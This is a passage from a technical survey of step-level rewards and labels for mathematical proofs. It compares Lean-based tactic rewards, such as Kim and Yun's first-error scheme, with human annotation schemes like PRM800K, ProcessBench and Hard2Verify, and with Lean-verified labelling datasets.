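Over a whole proof, these rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one, so a detour adds nothing to the total. If a model applies `symm` twice and returns to the same goal, the rewards for the two steps cancel. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that rewards of this form, under certain conditions, leave the best strategy unchanged.

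Kim and Yun use this idea to interpret their method. In their model, the chance of completion is the product of the chances of avoiding an error at each remaining step:

$$V(s_t) = \prod_{k>t} q(s_{k-1})$$

where q is the probability that the next tactic has no error. Each accepted step removes one factor from the product, so the value rises until the first error and then drops to zero. The three levels of their reward follow the same order, with successful proofs at the top, steps before an error in the middle, and steps from the error on at the bottom.

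An accepted step raises the chance of completion only on average. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, after any accepted tactic. This average is correct, because five in nine accepted tactics are `right` and the other four are `left`. But the actual chance is 1 after `right` and 0 after `left`, so the average doesn't show that `left` is a dead end.

The actual rewards also differ from the ideal because they depend on how the proof ends. A change in the chance of completion depends only on the states before and after the step, but Kim and Yun's reward for the same opening `apply And.intro` is 1 if the model later finishes the proof and −0.05 if it doesn't. The rewards within any one proof can be written as changes in some quantity, but no single quantity works for all proofs, so the 1999 result doesn't cover their method. Kim and Yun describe the interpretation as a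 guide to design and claim no guarantee.

A developer could estimate the chance of completion directly by having the model try to finish the proof several times from each intermediate state and counting the successes. This would detect a bad `left`, because every continuation would fail. But it takes a lot of compute, since eight continuations after each step of a single forty-step proof would mean 320 more attempts.

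A learned process reward model might predict the chance with less compute. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with one because they knew of no large dataset of labelled Lean steps to train it on. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) addresses the problem of building such a model for Lean 4. According to the paper, the model has to judge a step together with the goal, since a true statement may be useless in the current state and a terse tactic may be exactly right.

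### Rewards for other features of a proof

Lean's output includes more than errors, and some researchers have tried to reward other parts of it. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a proof, read Lean's response and revise. Their main reward was for success or failure, with a small addition for correct formatting. In separate runs they added a reward for one of three features:

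- the number of tactics in the proof;
- the average "power" of its tactics, from a list that rates automatic tactics such as `ring` and `simp` highly;
- the share of open goals that a tactic closes, $\max(0,\ 1 - g_{\text{after}}/g_{\text{before}})$.

With 32 attempts per problem, the original model solved 63.1% of MiniF2F. Training with the plain reward raised this to 68.4%. Adding the tactic count to that reward gave 69.2%, adding automation gave 68.0%, and adding goal reduction gave 67.2%. Compared with the plain reward, these runs solved two more, one fewer and three fewer problems. Ji and colleagues report no error bars for them, so the differences may all be noise.

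Even the small gain from the tactic count is hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues describe fewer tactics as a sign of better reasoning, but their formula, as printed, adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs. The result for goal reduction is less surprising, because splitting a conjunction turns one goal into two and therefore scores 0, the same as a step that does nothing.

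These experiments also test something different from Kim and Yun's. Ji and colleagues gave the extra rewards only for successful proofs, so a sound step in a failed proof got no credit. They trained with 24 attempts per theorem, on theorems the model could prove in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. Their method discards groups of attempts with no success, in which a tactic reward would have been the only signal.

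Letting the model read Lean's messages brought a bigger improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without these messages, raised the score from 63.1% to 65.5%, while training with them reached 68.4% using the same reward and algorithm. An error message contains far more information than a numerical reward. It can show that `hy` has the wrong type and give the expected type, which a model can use to repair the line at once.

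### More valid tactics, hardly any more theorems

In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) rewarded each tactic separately, without waiting for the end of the proof. They started from ReProver, a model that writes one tactic at a time and had learned by imitating human proofs. Many of its failures came from tactics that Lean rejected. At each state in a human proof, the model proposed eight tactics. The researchers ran each one in Lean and used GRPO to compare the rewards within the group.

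A rejected tactic got 0. An accepted one got a reward based on x, the number of open goals before the tactic minus the number after it:

$$R = 2\ln\big(1 + e^{x/2}\big)$$

A tactic that closes one goal gets a reward of 1.95. One that leaves the number of goals unchanged gets 1.39, and one that splits a goal in two gets 0.95. All accepted tactics get higher rewards than all rejected ones, but an `intros` with nothing to introduce gets a higher reward than a useful split. On 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1, `left` and `right` get the same reward, even though `left` leaves the false goal 0 = 1.

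After training, the share of proposed tactics that Lean accepted rose from 40.77% to 51.01%, and the share of states with no acceptable proposal fell from 12.74% to 7.44%. But the share of theorems proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21%, and from 40.86% to 41.11% on a harder set of test theorems.

The main benefit was speed. Lean discards rejected tactics during a search anyway, so proposing fewer of them mostly saves time. Rajaee and colleagues found that the trained model needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems. The training states all came from finished human proofs, so the model never had to continue from a state where the proof could not be completed, and its reward depended only on the next tactic.

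In another of their experiments, a model became better at writing tactics that Lean accepts but worse at proving theorems. The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one not. Here, Lean had accepted the preferred tactic and rejected the other. In one version, which used fresh proposals from the model during training, the share of accepted tactics rose to 44.75%, but the model proved only 50.85% of the theorems, fewer than before. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught the model to prefer longer tactics, which were not necessarily useful.

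### Ending the attempt at the first failure

The penalties in Kim and Yun's standard method are small, at most a tenth of the reward for a successful proof, and the model continues writing after a mistake. *Peano Player*, a system from 2026, is much stricter. It receives the new proof state after each tactic, and the first tactic that fails ends the attempt and incurs a penalty as large as the reward for a complete proof. The first-error rule is literally true here because there are no steps after the first error.

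The researchers tested the system on equations about the natural numbers, built from a few basic rules, in an environment that can generate any number of provable theorems at a chosen difficulty. Showing the model the proof state and penalizing failure each improved its success rate. With both, the rate was more than four times that of the strongest baseline, and ten times on the hardest theorems.

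These effects are far larger than those in the Lean experiments, and the setting may be part of the reason. When a tactic rewrites one side of an equation using a known equality, the new goal is usually equivalent to the old one. An accepted step therefore rarely leads to a dead end, so a model that avoids errors will usually stay on a path that can be completed. In full Lean, an accepted `left` or `clear` can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. All the theorems in the test environment are also provable, so the model never has to deal with a false goal.

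A large penalty for failed tactics also suits some provers better than others. A model that writes a single proof without backtracking needs to avoid mistakes. A search program can try eight tactics and keep the two that work, so a rejected tactic wastes little more than the time taken to run it. Penalizing rejections heavily when training a model for search could make it avoid risky tactics that are worth trying.

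### Choosing the size of a step

All these rewards depend on what counts as a step. In *Rethinking Supervision Granularity*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of step size in supervised training, where a model learns to imitate finished proofs. They split the same verified proofs into single tactics, left them whole, or divided them into segments that end whenever the number of open goals changes.

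For example, if a proof consists of `intro x`, `rw [h]` and `ring`, and one goal stays open until `ring` closes it, the three tactics form a single segment. In the three-line proof of "p and q and p", every tactic changes the number of goals, so each is its own segment.

The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each version with the same settings and repeated the evaluation five times. The table shows the share of MiniF2F problems solved for each of three sources of training proofs.

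| Source of proofs | Single tactics | Segments | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 63.11% ± 1.19 | 64.84% ± 0.53 | 61.64% ± 0.62 |
| LeanWorkbook | 59.02% ± 0.82 | 60.90% ± 0.62 | 54.67% ± 0.85 |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 63.11% ± 0.77 | 66.31% ± 0.79 | 55.90% ± 1.07 |

Training on segments gave the best results each time. Its advantage over training on whole proofs could come partly from the test procedure, since the whole-proof model normally wrote each proof in one go while the others searched. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran the whole-proof model with the segment-style search, and it still did worse than the model trained on segments.

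Longer pieces helped only when the cuts followed the goals. On the NuminaMath-LEAN proofs, the researchers also tried nine other ways of cutting, based on the number of tokens or on how much the text of the tactics or goals changed. The best of these scored 61.23%, below the 63.11% for single tactics.

The number of open goals seems to work better for dividing finished proofs into segments than as a reward, because dividing a proof doesn't require judging the quality of each step. The count is still a crude guide, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because a tactic can transform a goal completely without changing the number of goals. Their method also helps little when proofs are very short. About 46% of the LeanWorkbook training proofs have a single step, and on test problems from that source, single tactics did slightly better than segments (90.32% against 89.68%).

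Kim and Yun kept the single tactic as their unit. Nobody in these studies trained a model with a reward for each segment. Doing so would give fewer verdicts, but each might cover a more meaningful piece of the proof.

### What small models can show about strong ones

Most of these studies use the MiniF2F benchmark, but Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) leave it out of their tests in *h1* because modern models essentially saturate it. They gave general-purpose models a simple loop in which the model repeatedly edits a Lean file and receives the errors and open goals after every edit. With GPT-5.5, the loop proved all 670 solvable problems among the 672 in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

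A gain of three MiniF2F problems in a 7-billion-parameter model therefore gives no estimate of what a tactic reward would do for a system like this. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit could be smaller for stronger models. Their method, which combined reinforcement learning with Lean's messages, added 5.3 points to a model that started at 63.1%, but only 1.0 to one that started at 75.6%. They also found only 1,700 suitable training problems for the stronger model, compared with 3,800 for the weaker one, because the stronger model could already solve many of the others reliably.

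Tactic rewards could arguably matter more for strong models. Their developers can train them on very hard problems, where most groups contain no success and so get no signal from the outcome reward. The proofs are also much longer. Kim and Yun limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, while the longest accepted proof in the experiments by Moalla and colleagues had 7,124 lines. A single pass or fail gives very little information about an attempt that long. But a long attempt leaves more room for sound steps that lead nowhere, which a reward based on Lean's errors can't detect.

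A scheme that scores `left` and `right` equally does so for a model of any size, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger model may learn to avoid dead ends from the outcome reward, but it won't learn this from the tactic reward.

The first-error rule would need rethinking, however, because it assumes that an attempt can't recover from a mistake. That is true of a model that writes one proof from beginning to end, but a model in Moalla and colleagues' loop constantly makes mistakes, reads the messages and repairs the file. One accepted attempt went through 1,123 rounds of reflection. Applied to the full record of such an attempt, the rule would mark almost everything after the first rejected edit as wrong, including the steps that produced the proof.

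## Annotation studies: what people record when they label algebra steps

The training experiments used Lean to decide which steps were correct. For solutions in ordinary language, researchers have often asked people to decide, so the labels depend on the instructions those people follow. Annotators are usually told to judge whether a line is true and follows from the earlier lines. They may also be told to judge whether it leads toward the answer, is a sensible thing to try, or explains enough.

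### Four sets of labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected labels at DeepMind for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They found that rewarding only the final answer produced about as many right answers as supervising the steps, but more faulty reasoning behind those answers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gathered far more labels at OpenAI for MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Their reward models trained on step labels picked out correct solutions much more reliably than those trained on final answers. Researchers still use the OpenAI labels, released as PRM800K, although today's models are far stronger than either team's.

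Two later datasets test whether a model can find mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses mostly competition and olympiad problems, and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended.

| Labels | A step is | The labeller records | Labellers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | one line | the first major mistake, if any | 21 people who passed a test, later cut to 17 for the training labels | 1,560 training solutions, 9,856 steps |
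| PRM800K, 2023 | one line | positive, neutral or negative | people who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time | about 75,000 solutions, 800,000 steps |
| ProcessBench, 2024 | one paragraph, after a language model has redrawn the breaks | the first error, if any | experts with doctoral-level mathematics | 3,400 solutions, roughly 26,000 steps |
| Hard2Verify, 2025 | a passage that the solver tagged as a step | correct or incorrect, for every step | 52 people, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps |

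(The 26,000 is an estimate from the average solution lengths in ProcessBench.)

As in Lean, whoever writes the solution largely decides how big a step is. OpenAI trained its model to put each step on a new line. The ProcessBench solutions came from twelve models, some of which broke their text into fragments while others wrote long paragraphs containing several ideas. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had another language model insert new ones. This model also changed the text in under 0.5% of cases, so they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

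### More than validity

The DeepMind instructions define a major mistake as a step that expresses incorrect information, or one that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. The second condition covers dead ends, so a labeller would have to reject Lean's `left` on the goal 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1, even though the step is locally sound.

PRM800K has a different rule for wrong turns. Its instructions call the three options Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step is correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and insightful, meaning that a smart person might try it. It may lead in the wrong direction, as long as this isn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted its model to learn to recover from failed attempts. So a true statement that leads to a dead end could be labeled Great in PRM800K and a major mistake in the other dataset.

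An Okay step is correct but adds little. In one released example, the problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first line of the solution restates this aim, and the second proposes factoring both numbers. The labeller marked both lines neutral. The next line factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeller marked it negative. Lean would have nothing to check in the first two lines, because they only announce a plan.

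Another example in the instructions asks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A solver might list 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 and so on to find the pattern. Labellers rate the first few lines Great, but switch to Okay if the list goes on so long that the solver is stalling. They may choose to switch anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰. Lean would accept every line, because all the equations are true.

The instructions also limit how much work a step may leave to the reader. A labeller should be able to check a step within about 30 seconds, and should mark it Bad if checking takes pencil and paper. In the earlier problem, Lean's `grind` proved a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 − c⁴ in one step. A solution that just stated this result would be correct, but most labellers would need paper to confirm it and would have to mark it Bad. *VersaPRM* (2025) presents a process reward model trained on synthetic data from several subjects. It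 uses very similar criteria, including the rule that a step is bad if it takes extensive effort to verify.

Lightman and colleagues describe PRM800K's labels differently in their main text and appendix. In the main text, a neutral step may be "subtly misleading" or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step must be reasonable and appropriate, and a positive step must also make progress. A valid but misleading step is therefore neutral by the first description and arguably negative by the second. The researchers allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps, and they got the best results by counting them as positive.

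ProcessBench lists four kinds of error: mathematical errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and errors of completeness, such as a missing condition or justification that affects the solution's validity. The list isn't exhaustive, and annotators also use their own judgement. They don't have to record the kind of error, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the problem is a wrong sum or a gap in the argument.

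Hard2Verify requires the most justification. If a step uses a theorem, annotators must check that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solver has applied it correctly. If a solver writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", annotators must check whether it does. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how certain sequences spread out over an interval. The annotators objected that it should have stated the estimate and the choice of n explicitly, and that it had missed a case. An open model accepted the same step.

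### Steps after a mistake

Suppose a solver calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, and then uses that value to derive x + 5 = 7. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether the second line is correct, so the task in ProcessBench is to find only the first error. In the DeepMind data, every step from the first major mistake onwards automatically counts as incorrect. During the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step, which saved work and made it easier to compare step labels with labels for whole answers.

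Hard2Verify labels the later steps too, and marks a step wrong if it depends on a mistake. In an example from its instructions, a solver writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are incorrect, although 3 + 5 is 8. A later step that doesn't use the mistake can still be correct, so if a proof has two independent cases and only the first is wrong, Hard2Verify can accept the steps of the second. Kim and Yun's first-error rule for Lean would reject them.

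Lean usually judges a step separately from errors in earlier steps. If the proof of an intermediate claim fails, for example, Lean can still accept a later tactic that uses the claim. Hard2Verify would mark the corresponding step wrong.

### How far labellers agree

The DeepMind team had two people label 20% of the training solutions. The annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915. These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers had already used the same solutions to remove four annotators who often disagreed with others.

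Agreement was much lower for solutions with correct final answers. Labellers gave the same verdict on the whole solution 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions contain no mistake, so two labellers who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. The two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a fairly clear mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle.

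This uncertainty has a large effect on the results. For one of their models, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning was 7.9% if both labellers had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did. The researchers also printed five randomly chosen solutions that had right answers but that annotators had marked as faulty. They thought one of the five was correct and that the annotator had objected only to a blank line.

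OpenAI tested each candidate labeller on 30 problems, and those who matched the researchers' reference labels at least 75% of the time could join. The researchers then mixed more test problems into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. These checks keep labellers close to the researchers' reading of the instructions, including what counts as reasonable or insightful.

For ProcessBench, three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth expert was added, and then a fifth. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts gave it the same label, and discarded about 30%. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the remaining solutions.

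| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The experts must have agreed less often across all the solutions they labelled than across those kept in ProcessBench, because the solutions they disagreed on most were removed. A model that scores high on ProcessBench therefore agrees with experts on solutions where most experts agree with each other. The experts also had reference solutions. Without them, they had hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve.

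For Hard2Verify, one annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. Grading took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing took 63.

Two audits checked step labels produced automatically. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which is about writing software tests, researchers corrected 46 of the 450 labels they inspected, or about 10%. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which is about models that search for documents to answer a question, researchers labelled 50 solutions by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of the steps. When a leading AI model checked the labels, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of that audit, so 0.12 is a rough figure. Neither audit gives an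 error rate for human labels on algebra, but the second suggests that usefulness is much harder to agree on than correctness.

### Labels computed from the final answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built their training labels without people. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, a model called the completer finishes the solution N times from that step, and a program compares the results with the known answer. The "soft" label is the share that match:

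$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of correct final answers}}{N}$$

The "hard" label is 1 if at least one answer matches and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The main experiments used hard labels with eight continuations, on about 440,000 solutions.

This method can give a correct step the label 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the problem. It can also give a wrong step the label 1 if a continuation corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck. *SCAN* (2025) also attributes noise in such labels to completers' mistakes. With hard labels, more continuations make the second error more likely. If a wrong step still leads to the right answer one time in ten, it will be labelled correct 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. Wang and colleagues labelled 160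 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more.

The same method would be more reliable in Lean. If a model completes a proof from some state and the kernel accepts it, that state could certainly be completed. A matching number in an algebra problem is much weaker evidence, because bad reasoning can also lead to the right number. In ProcessBench, experts found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest source.

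Human and computed labels are good for different purposes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on the human labels in PRM800K, on labels from a language model, and on labels computed from continuations. On ProcessBench, the human labels gave the best results with the least data, and the computed labels gave the worst. The ranking reversed when the models had to pick the best of eight solutions. This makes sense because picking a solution mainly requires predicting whether its final answer is right, which is what the computed labels measure.

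### Dividing by x

Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers x with x · x = x. A solver divides both sides by x and concludes that x = 1. This loses the solution x = 0, so a labeller marks the division wrong. The division is an error under the DeepMind definition because the solver can't recover the lost solution without undoing the step, and under ProcessBench's because the condition that x is not 0 is missing.

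The same argument looks like this in Lean, where ℝ stands for the real numbers:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : x * x = x) : x = 1 := by
  have h1 : x * x = x * 1 := by rw [mul_one, h]
  refine mul_left_cancel₀ ?_ h1
  -- ⊢ x ≠ 0
```

The first tactic rewrites the equation so that x is a factor on both sides. The second applies the cancellation lemma, which states that if a is not 0 and a · b = a · c, then b = c. It uses h1 for the equation and leaves the other condition, x ≠ 0, as a new goal. Lean accepts this step because a proof of x ≠ 0 would complete the argument, but no such proof exists, since x = 0 satisfies both hypotheses. Lean reports an error only when the script ends with the goal still open or a later tactic fails to prove it. Under Kim and Yun's reward, the cancellation would therefore get the smaller penalty for a step before the error, and the failed attempt to prove x ≠ 0 would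 get the larger one.

In this version, the theorem is false from the start, so no tactic has made a provable goal unprovable. If the conclusion is corrected to x = 0 ∨ x = 1, a prover that copies the solver's argument has to choose x = 1 with `right` before it cancels, and that choice makes the goal unprovable. The labeller blames the division, Lean reports the error at x ≠ 0 or at the end of the proof, and a search for the first unprovable goal would stop at `right`. The prover can repair the proof by first splitting it into the cases x = 0 and x ≠ 0. The first case gives x = 0 directly, and the second supplies the condition that the cancellation lemma needs.

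The solver's wording can also change which line a human labels as bad. PRM800K's instructions discuss a similar equation, x² + x = 0. A line that divides by x on the condition that x isn't 0, leaving x + 1 = 0, is good, or perhaps only okay. The next line, which gives −1 as the answer, is bad because the case x = 0 is missing. The labeller and Lean would both accept the division here. Hard2Verify has a comparable rule. When a proof leaves out a case, annotators mark the conclusion wrong because the missing case has no line of its own.

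The computed label also depends on the question. If the problem asks for the sum of all solutions to x · x = x, the correct answer is 0 + 1 = 1. A solver who divides both sides by x loses the solution 0 but still gets 1, so Math-Shepherd's method would probably label the faulty division correct.

#### When the division itself is a theorem

A Lean user could also divide both sides literally, without the cancellation lemma:

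```
have h2 : x * x / x = x / x := by rw [h]
```

Lean accepts the division that the labeller marked wrong, with no condition on x. The new equation is true even when x is 0, because Lean's library and Isabelle both define x/0 as 0, which makes both sides 0. Functions in both systems must return a value for every input, and 0 is a convenient choice for division by zero. Simplifying the left side to x is also valid for every x. Only replacing x/x with 1 requires x ≠ 0, so the mistake now appears in that step.

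Defining division by zero to give 0 doesn't lead to a contradiction in Lean or Isabelle, because rules such as x · (1/x) = 1 still require x to be nonzero. But it turns lines that a person would call meaningless, such as 1/0 = 0, into theorems. A teacher who sets the equation 1/x = 0 expects the answer "no solution", whereas in both systems x = 0 is a solution. A formal version of the exercise would need the condition x ≠ 0 to match what the teacher means.

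### What people can judge without a proof assistant

People can label any solution they understand, without first translating it into a formal language. This matters most when the mistake is in the words. Uesato and colleagues describe a problem in which someone goes out three times a day, changes face masks twice each time, and needs to know how many masks two days will take. One model correctly found that the person uses six masks a day, but then explained that "there are 2 days in a day", so the total was 6 × 2 = 12. The answer is right, and Lean would accept the arithmetic. Only someone reading the sentence would notice the nonsensical explanation, and that mistake could matter a great deal to a student learning from the solution.

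A person can also judge whether a step is relevant. Lean accepts `intros` when there is nothing to introduce, and `symm` twice in a row. PRM800K's neutral label is partly for steps like these, which are correct but make no progress. Its negative label covers steps that lead to an obvious dead end or go in circles. A person can also recognize a good idea in a line that Lean would reject for a minor wording error.

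These judgements take a long time when the mathematics is hard. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of work for 200 solutions, or over two and a half hours each. That is feasible for a test set, but labelling Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions at the same rate would take more than a million hours.

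## Studies that put Lean's verdict and an informal judgement on the same proofs

Lean can often check a proof in seconds, far faster than the experts who labelled Hard2Verify, so several research groups have used it to label proofs written in ordinary language. Some compared its verdicts with those of people or an AI model. These other judges nearly always agreed when Lean accepted a step, as long as the Lean version meant the same as the original, but they often judged the mathematics correct when Lean rejected a step.

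### One line of Lean for each sentence

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorem statements, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a proof of each in numbered steps, with a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a matching line of Lean in every step. The researchers did not show the model Lean's response, because the model would then have repaired the mistakes they wanted to label.

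Lean can check every step when each informal step is paired with a formal version. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an experiment without such pairs, in which a model wrote out its reasoning and then a complete Lean proof. The model earned the reward only 13.77% of the time on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on another. The few proofs that compiled were typically a single automatic tactic, so Lean's verdict did not show whether the separate reasoning steps were correct.

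In the paired proofs, Lean's first error can be traced to one sentence. A second model used the error message to classify the fault as either mathematical or only in the Lean code. If the fault was only in the code, the model had one attempt to repair it without changing the argument. If the proof compiled, the model checked that the sentences matched the Lean lines. In a proof with a mathematical error, the first failing step and all later ones count as incorrect, as in Kim and Yun's first-error rule. The final dataset, LeanPRM, has 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 labelled steps.

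One rejected proof shows why the second model was necessary. The theorem is that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The third step uses the fact that x − y always divides x^m − y^m, which is what the proof needs. But the Lean line cited the library's lemma for this fact in a form that the installed version of the library didn't accept, so Lean rejected the step.

### Acceptance is better evidence than rejection

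To check the labels, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 100 proofs with the labels removed and asked for the first incorrect or unjustified step in each. It returned 99 usable answers. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

A second audit examined 30 rejected steps for each type of failure. The shares in the last column describe the data before the researchers filtered it.

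| Type of failure | Side | Steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | formal | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied theorem | formal | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | formal | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Misused automation | formal | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

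The researchers removed every proof that first failed for one of the four formal reasons, just over a third of the incorrect ones. They kept the two largest mathematical classes, although the judge also considered 13 of 30 steps sound in each. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these are correct steps that failed for formal reasons and that the second model misclassified. The two classes make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs, so the step labelled as the first error may be sound in roughly a fifth of those proofs, even if all labels in the other classes are right. With only 30 steps per class, this is a rough estimate.

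The judge was a model from the same family as the ones that wrote the proofs. On the researchers' benchmark, it agreed with every label in only 80.3% of the proofs. In the second audit, the judge was also told that a proof checker had flagged the step, which might have made it more likely to find fault. These figures therefore measure agreement between Lean and one AI model, and either could be wrong.

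Still, acceptance and rejection differ for a good reason. If the whole proof compiles and each sentence matches its Lean line, Lean has confirmed every claim. A rejection shows only that one attempt to write the step in Lean failed. In *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system that checks solutions step by step in Lean, a correct step can fail because the translation produces a false statement or because the prover runs out of attempts. The system therefore combines the outcomes of all the steps into one score for the solution, rather than treating a failed proof as an error.

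The judge's near-perfect agreement on correct proofs applies only to complete proofs. In a failed proof, a step that Lean accepts can still be a mistake. One problem in the dataset asks for a proof that, for every bound N, some number n greater than N has a certain property. The model's proof tries n = 1. Lean accepts this step, so the step gets the label "correct", although 1 can't be greater than every N. The first "incorrect" label comes two steps later, where the proof has to show that 1 > N. Under DeepMind's rule for human labellers, the choice of 1 would be the first error.

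One proof attempt stops too soon, ending with the sentence "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i" before it reaches the conclusion. The definition is harmless, but it gets the "incorrect" label because it is the last step of an unfinished proof. Four commercial models accepted all nineteen steps. They were right about the definition but did not flag that the proof was unfinished.

### Human experts and Lean on students' proofs

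In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) compared Lean's verdicts with those of human experts. Students write proofs in ordinary language, and the system turns each claim into a Lean statement. A language model then tries to prove the statement, retrying after errors until it succeeds or reaches a limit. In 23 sessions, students on a university linear algebra course wrote 137 proofs. Two researchers who knew the course judged the steps, and the course instructor settled their disagreements.

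The experts found 1,038 correct steps, 117 wrong ones and 4 that were too ambiguous to judge. They also checked each Lean version and found that it kept the student's meaning for 1,020 of the correct steps and 95 of the wrong ones. The table shows the system's verdicts on these 1,115 steps.

| Experts' verdict | System accepted | System rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 980 | 40 |
| Wrong | 1 | 94 |

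The two verdicts agree on 96% of these steps, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.80. Only 1 of the 981 accepted steps was wrong, and Lean never checked that one, because the system had misclassified it as a restatement of a known fact. But 40 of the 134 rejected steps, or 30%, were correct.

Some of the 40 followed an unusual approach that the system's fast but fairly weak prover couldn't handle. In others, the student had left out something a reader would assume. For example, a student might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices, and the system might treat them as ordinary numbers.

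Because a typical proof in the study had about eight steps, rejecting 4% of correct steps affected a much larger share of proofs. The system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and called another 4 incomplete. A training scheme that gives no reward after any rejection would therefore have failed about a quarter of the students' correct proofs.

The experts judged steps against each question's marking scheme, so they could mark a mathematically valid step wrong if its level of detail didn't fit the scheme. The comparison is still better evidence than the LeanPRM audit, because the judges were people who knew the material. A formal rejection is also probably stronger evidence that a step is wrong here than in LeanPRM, because Guo and colleagues let the prover search for any proof of the student's claim, while LeanPRM's labels depend on one line of Lean with at most one repair.

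### Training a verifier on Lean's labels

Imperfect labels can still be useful for training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to read a proof in ordinary language and label every step. They used GRPO, with a reward of

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V$$

for an incorrect proof. Here $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its verdict on the whole proof is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect and the model flags only the last one. Then $R_c$ is 1 and $R_i$ is 0.5, so the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. A model that labels every step correct gets 0, because both $R_i$ and V are 0.

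The researchers trained a second copy of the model on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores in the table can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
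| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

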